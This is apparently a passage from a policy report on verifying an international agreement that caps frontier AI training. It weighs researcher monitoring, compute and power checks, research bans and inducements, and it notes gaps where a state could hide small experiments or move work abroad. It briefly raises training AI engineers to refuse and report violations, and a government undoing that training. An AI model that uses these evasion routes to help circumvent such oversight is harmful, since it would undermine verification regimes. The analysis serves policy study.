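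Travel reporting isn't among Scher's 28 mechanisms, but some governments already require it of people with security clearances. It could reveal repeated visits to a laboratory in a state outside the agreement, though most of the trips it recorded would be for conferences, weddings or visits to sick parents. A requirement to report trips could also easily become a requirement to ask permission for them, as Chinese AI engineers have reportedly found.

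A drop in publications exposed a secret project in 1942, when Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. Monitoring publications intrudes little on privacy, but it is a poor way to identify individuals who have joined a secret project. Suppose inspectors watched 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom had joined one and stopped publishing. If 30% of the others also published nothing that year for ordinary reasons, the inspectors would flag about 3,070 people, only about 3% of whom had joined the project. It would make more sense to look for whole groups that stopped publishing at the same time, though even that works less well now that AI companies leave so much of their research unpublished.

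### Twenty returnees

Suppose a forgoing state has promised to train no model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, while a frontier state trains models with 10^27. In one year, 20 of the forgoing state's citizens return from frontier laboratories. Eight become professors, nine join a company that trains permitted models, and three go to a state institute that publishes nothing. Neither the researchers nor the state has broken the promise, because it limits only the number of operations used to train a model.

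On route A, the 20 returnees bring home the frontier laboratories' latest methods. The first few provide most of this knowledge, but all 20 together may cover every speciality that a large training run needs.

Route B begins when two of the professors and a dozen of their students move to a well-funded laboratory in a third state that hasn't joined the agreement. In Route C, the nine engineers at the company get used to working together on permitted models and could start a forbidden run quickly if the government gave them enough chips.

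| Provision | Route A: 20 people return | Route B: some move to a third state | Route C: the team stays ready at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap with chip inspections | Misses the return | Misses the project, whose chips are abroad | Misses the team but reveals a restart on monitored chips |
| Research ban with code review | Reveals unlisted methods in large permitted runs | Misses the project unless the third state joins | Prevents some practice but misses small experiments |
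| Staff lists and job monitoring | Reveal who returned and where they work | Reveal that people left, but not what they do now | Reveal that the team exists |
| Interviews | May reveal what the returnees do now | Miss those who have left | May reveal preparations |
| Protected reporting | Reveals little, since nobody has broken a rule | May reveal the project if its staff can reach inspectors | May reveal a restart, though less likely with a small team |
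| Travel reporting | Reveals the return | Reveals declared trips | Misses the team |
| Watching publications | May reveal the three who go quiet | May reveal a group that stops publishing | Misses a team that never published |

None of these provisions would prevent the 20 from going home, and human-rights law protects people's right to enter their own country. Inspectors would probably want to interview the three at the state institute first. Those three might be working on secret but permitted software for hospitals or the tax office.

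Route B has the weakest coverage, because most of the checks stop at the border of a state that hasn't joined.

### What chips and power use would show

An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, about three times the cap, would take 30,000 of these chips about 97 days. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would draw about 42 megawatts, which a state would struggle to hide at a site that inspectors visited.

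A permitted training run would use about the same amount of electricity whether or not the engineers used the returnees' methods. To notice the difference, an inspector would have to review the code or test the finished model for unexplained gains, and neither check would prove that the returnees were responsible.

Power readings also give only a rough indication of what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be hard to classify the work from power use if a state were trying to disguise it. They see more promise in limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, which would still let a data centre run finished models efficiently but would prevent it from training a large one efficiently.

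Small experiments would probably go unnoticed. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that about half of them had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight such chips would use about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. The returnees could therefore continue much of their research in a university basement without an inspector noticing.

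### Whether a compute cap is enough

People who favor a compute cap alone can argue from this that a research ban is unworkable. If inspectors can't find the experiments, a ban would mostly stop honest researchers from publishing. It would also be illiberal, because a doctoral student could break the law by testing an idea on a few chips. And if most large algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for past gains, a cap already holds back much of the benefit of new algorithms.

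Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a compute cap would fail without it, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model. The largest cluster their agreement allows outside monitored facilities, sixteen H100s, would need about five years for a training run of 10^24 operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The coalition could keep lowering the limits to compensate, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

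A ban could slow this progress even if inspectors missed most small experiments, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take ten years instead of one. Progress would probably slow less, since the people most willing to break the law might be unusually determined, and each extra researcher often adds less than the one before.

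AI systems that can do research themselves would weaken both the ban and the checks on people. A secret project would then need chips but few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer who might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government that wanted to cheat could try to undo that training, but the people who did the work might report it.

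Politics may matter more than either argument. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that states might prefer to start with steps that let AI research continue, though it advises against this. Amodei opposes even a pause in development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse powers to track researchers, but argue that superintelligence would give whoever controlled it far more dangerous powers.

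For an agreement meant to last two or three years, a cap with code review of large permitted runs seems better. It would restrict what a state does with its biggest computers while leaving professors free to teach and publish. It wouldn't catch a secret data centre, and it would achieve less each year as methods for small runs improved. An agreement meant to last for decades would probably also need some limits on research, even though these would reduce academic freedom.

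### Jobs and shared models as inducements

The MIRI draft relies mainly on penalties to influence researchers. Its notes cite the Moscow science centre as a precedent for paying experts to do other work, but Article IX doesn't require states to pay or employ anyone. Such grants have had mixed results. The draft does encourage AI research for particular uses, such as medicine and climate modelling, which would give some researchers interesting, lawful work.

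A frontier state could also offer residence. A 1992 American law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. A similar offer to AI researchers would shrink the team at home on route C. But researchers who then joined frontier laboratories would speed up the development that the forgoing state had given up, and any who later went home would add to route A.

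Jobs in a joint laboratory run by several states raise the same problem more directly, because the laboratory would train the people it was meant to keep occupied. If it reserved 200 posts for citizens of states that forgo frontier AI and filled them on three-year contracts, about 67 trained people would leave each year, and many would go home. If the posts were permanent and 2% to 4% of these staff left each year, only four to eight people would leave annually, though each would probably know more. A peaceful purpose isn't much protection in itself. A. Q. Khan, for example, learned about centrifuges while working for a contractor to a civilian company.

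The choice of work could reduce the risk, because someone who tests finished models for dangerous behaviour learns less about running a frontier training cluster than someone who helps train them. But the most ambitious researchers, whom the joint laboratory would most need to attract, might find testing dull.

Shared access to finished models would train far fewer people, because someone can use a model every day without learning how to build one. Such access could give a forgoing state's hospitals and companies much of what they would otherwise lose. The main danger is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The frontier state could limit how many answers each user received, but a hospital that kept reaching its limit might begin to question why its country couldn't have its own model.
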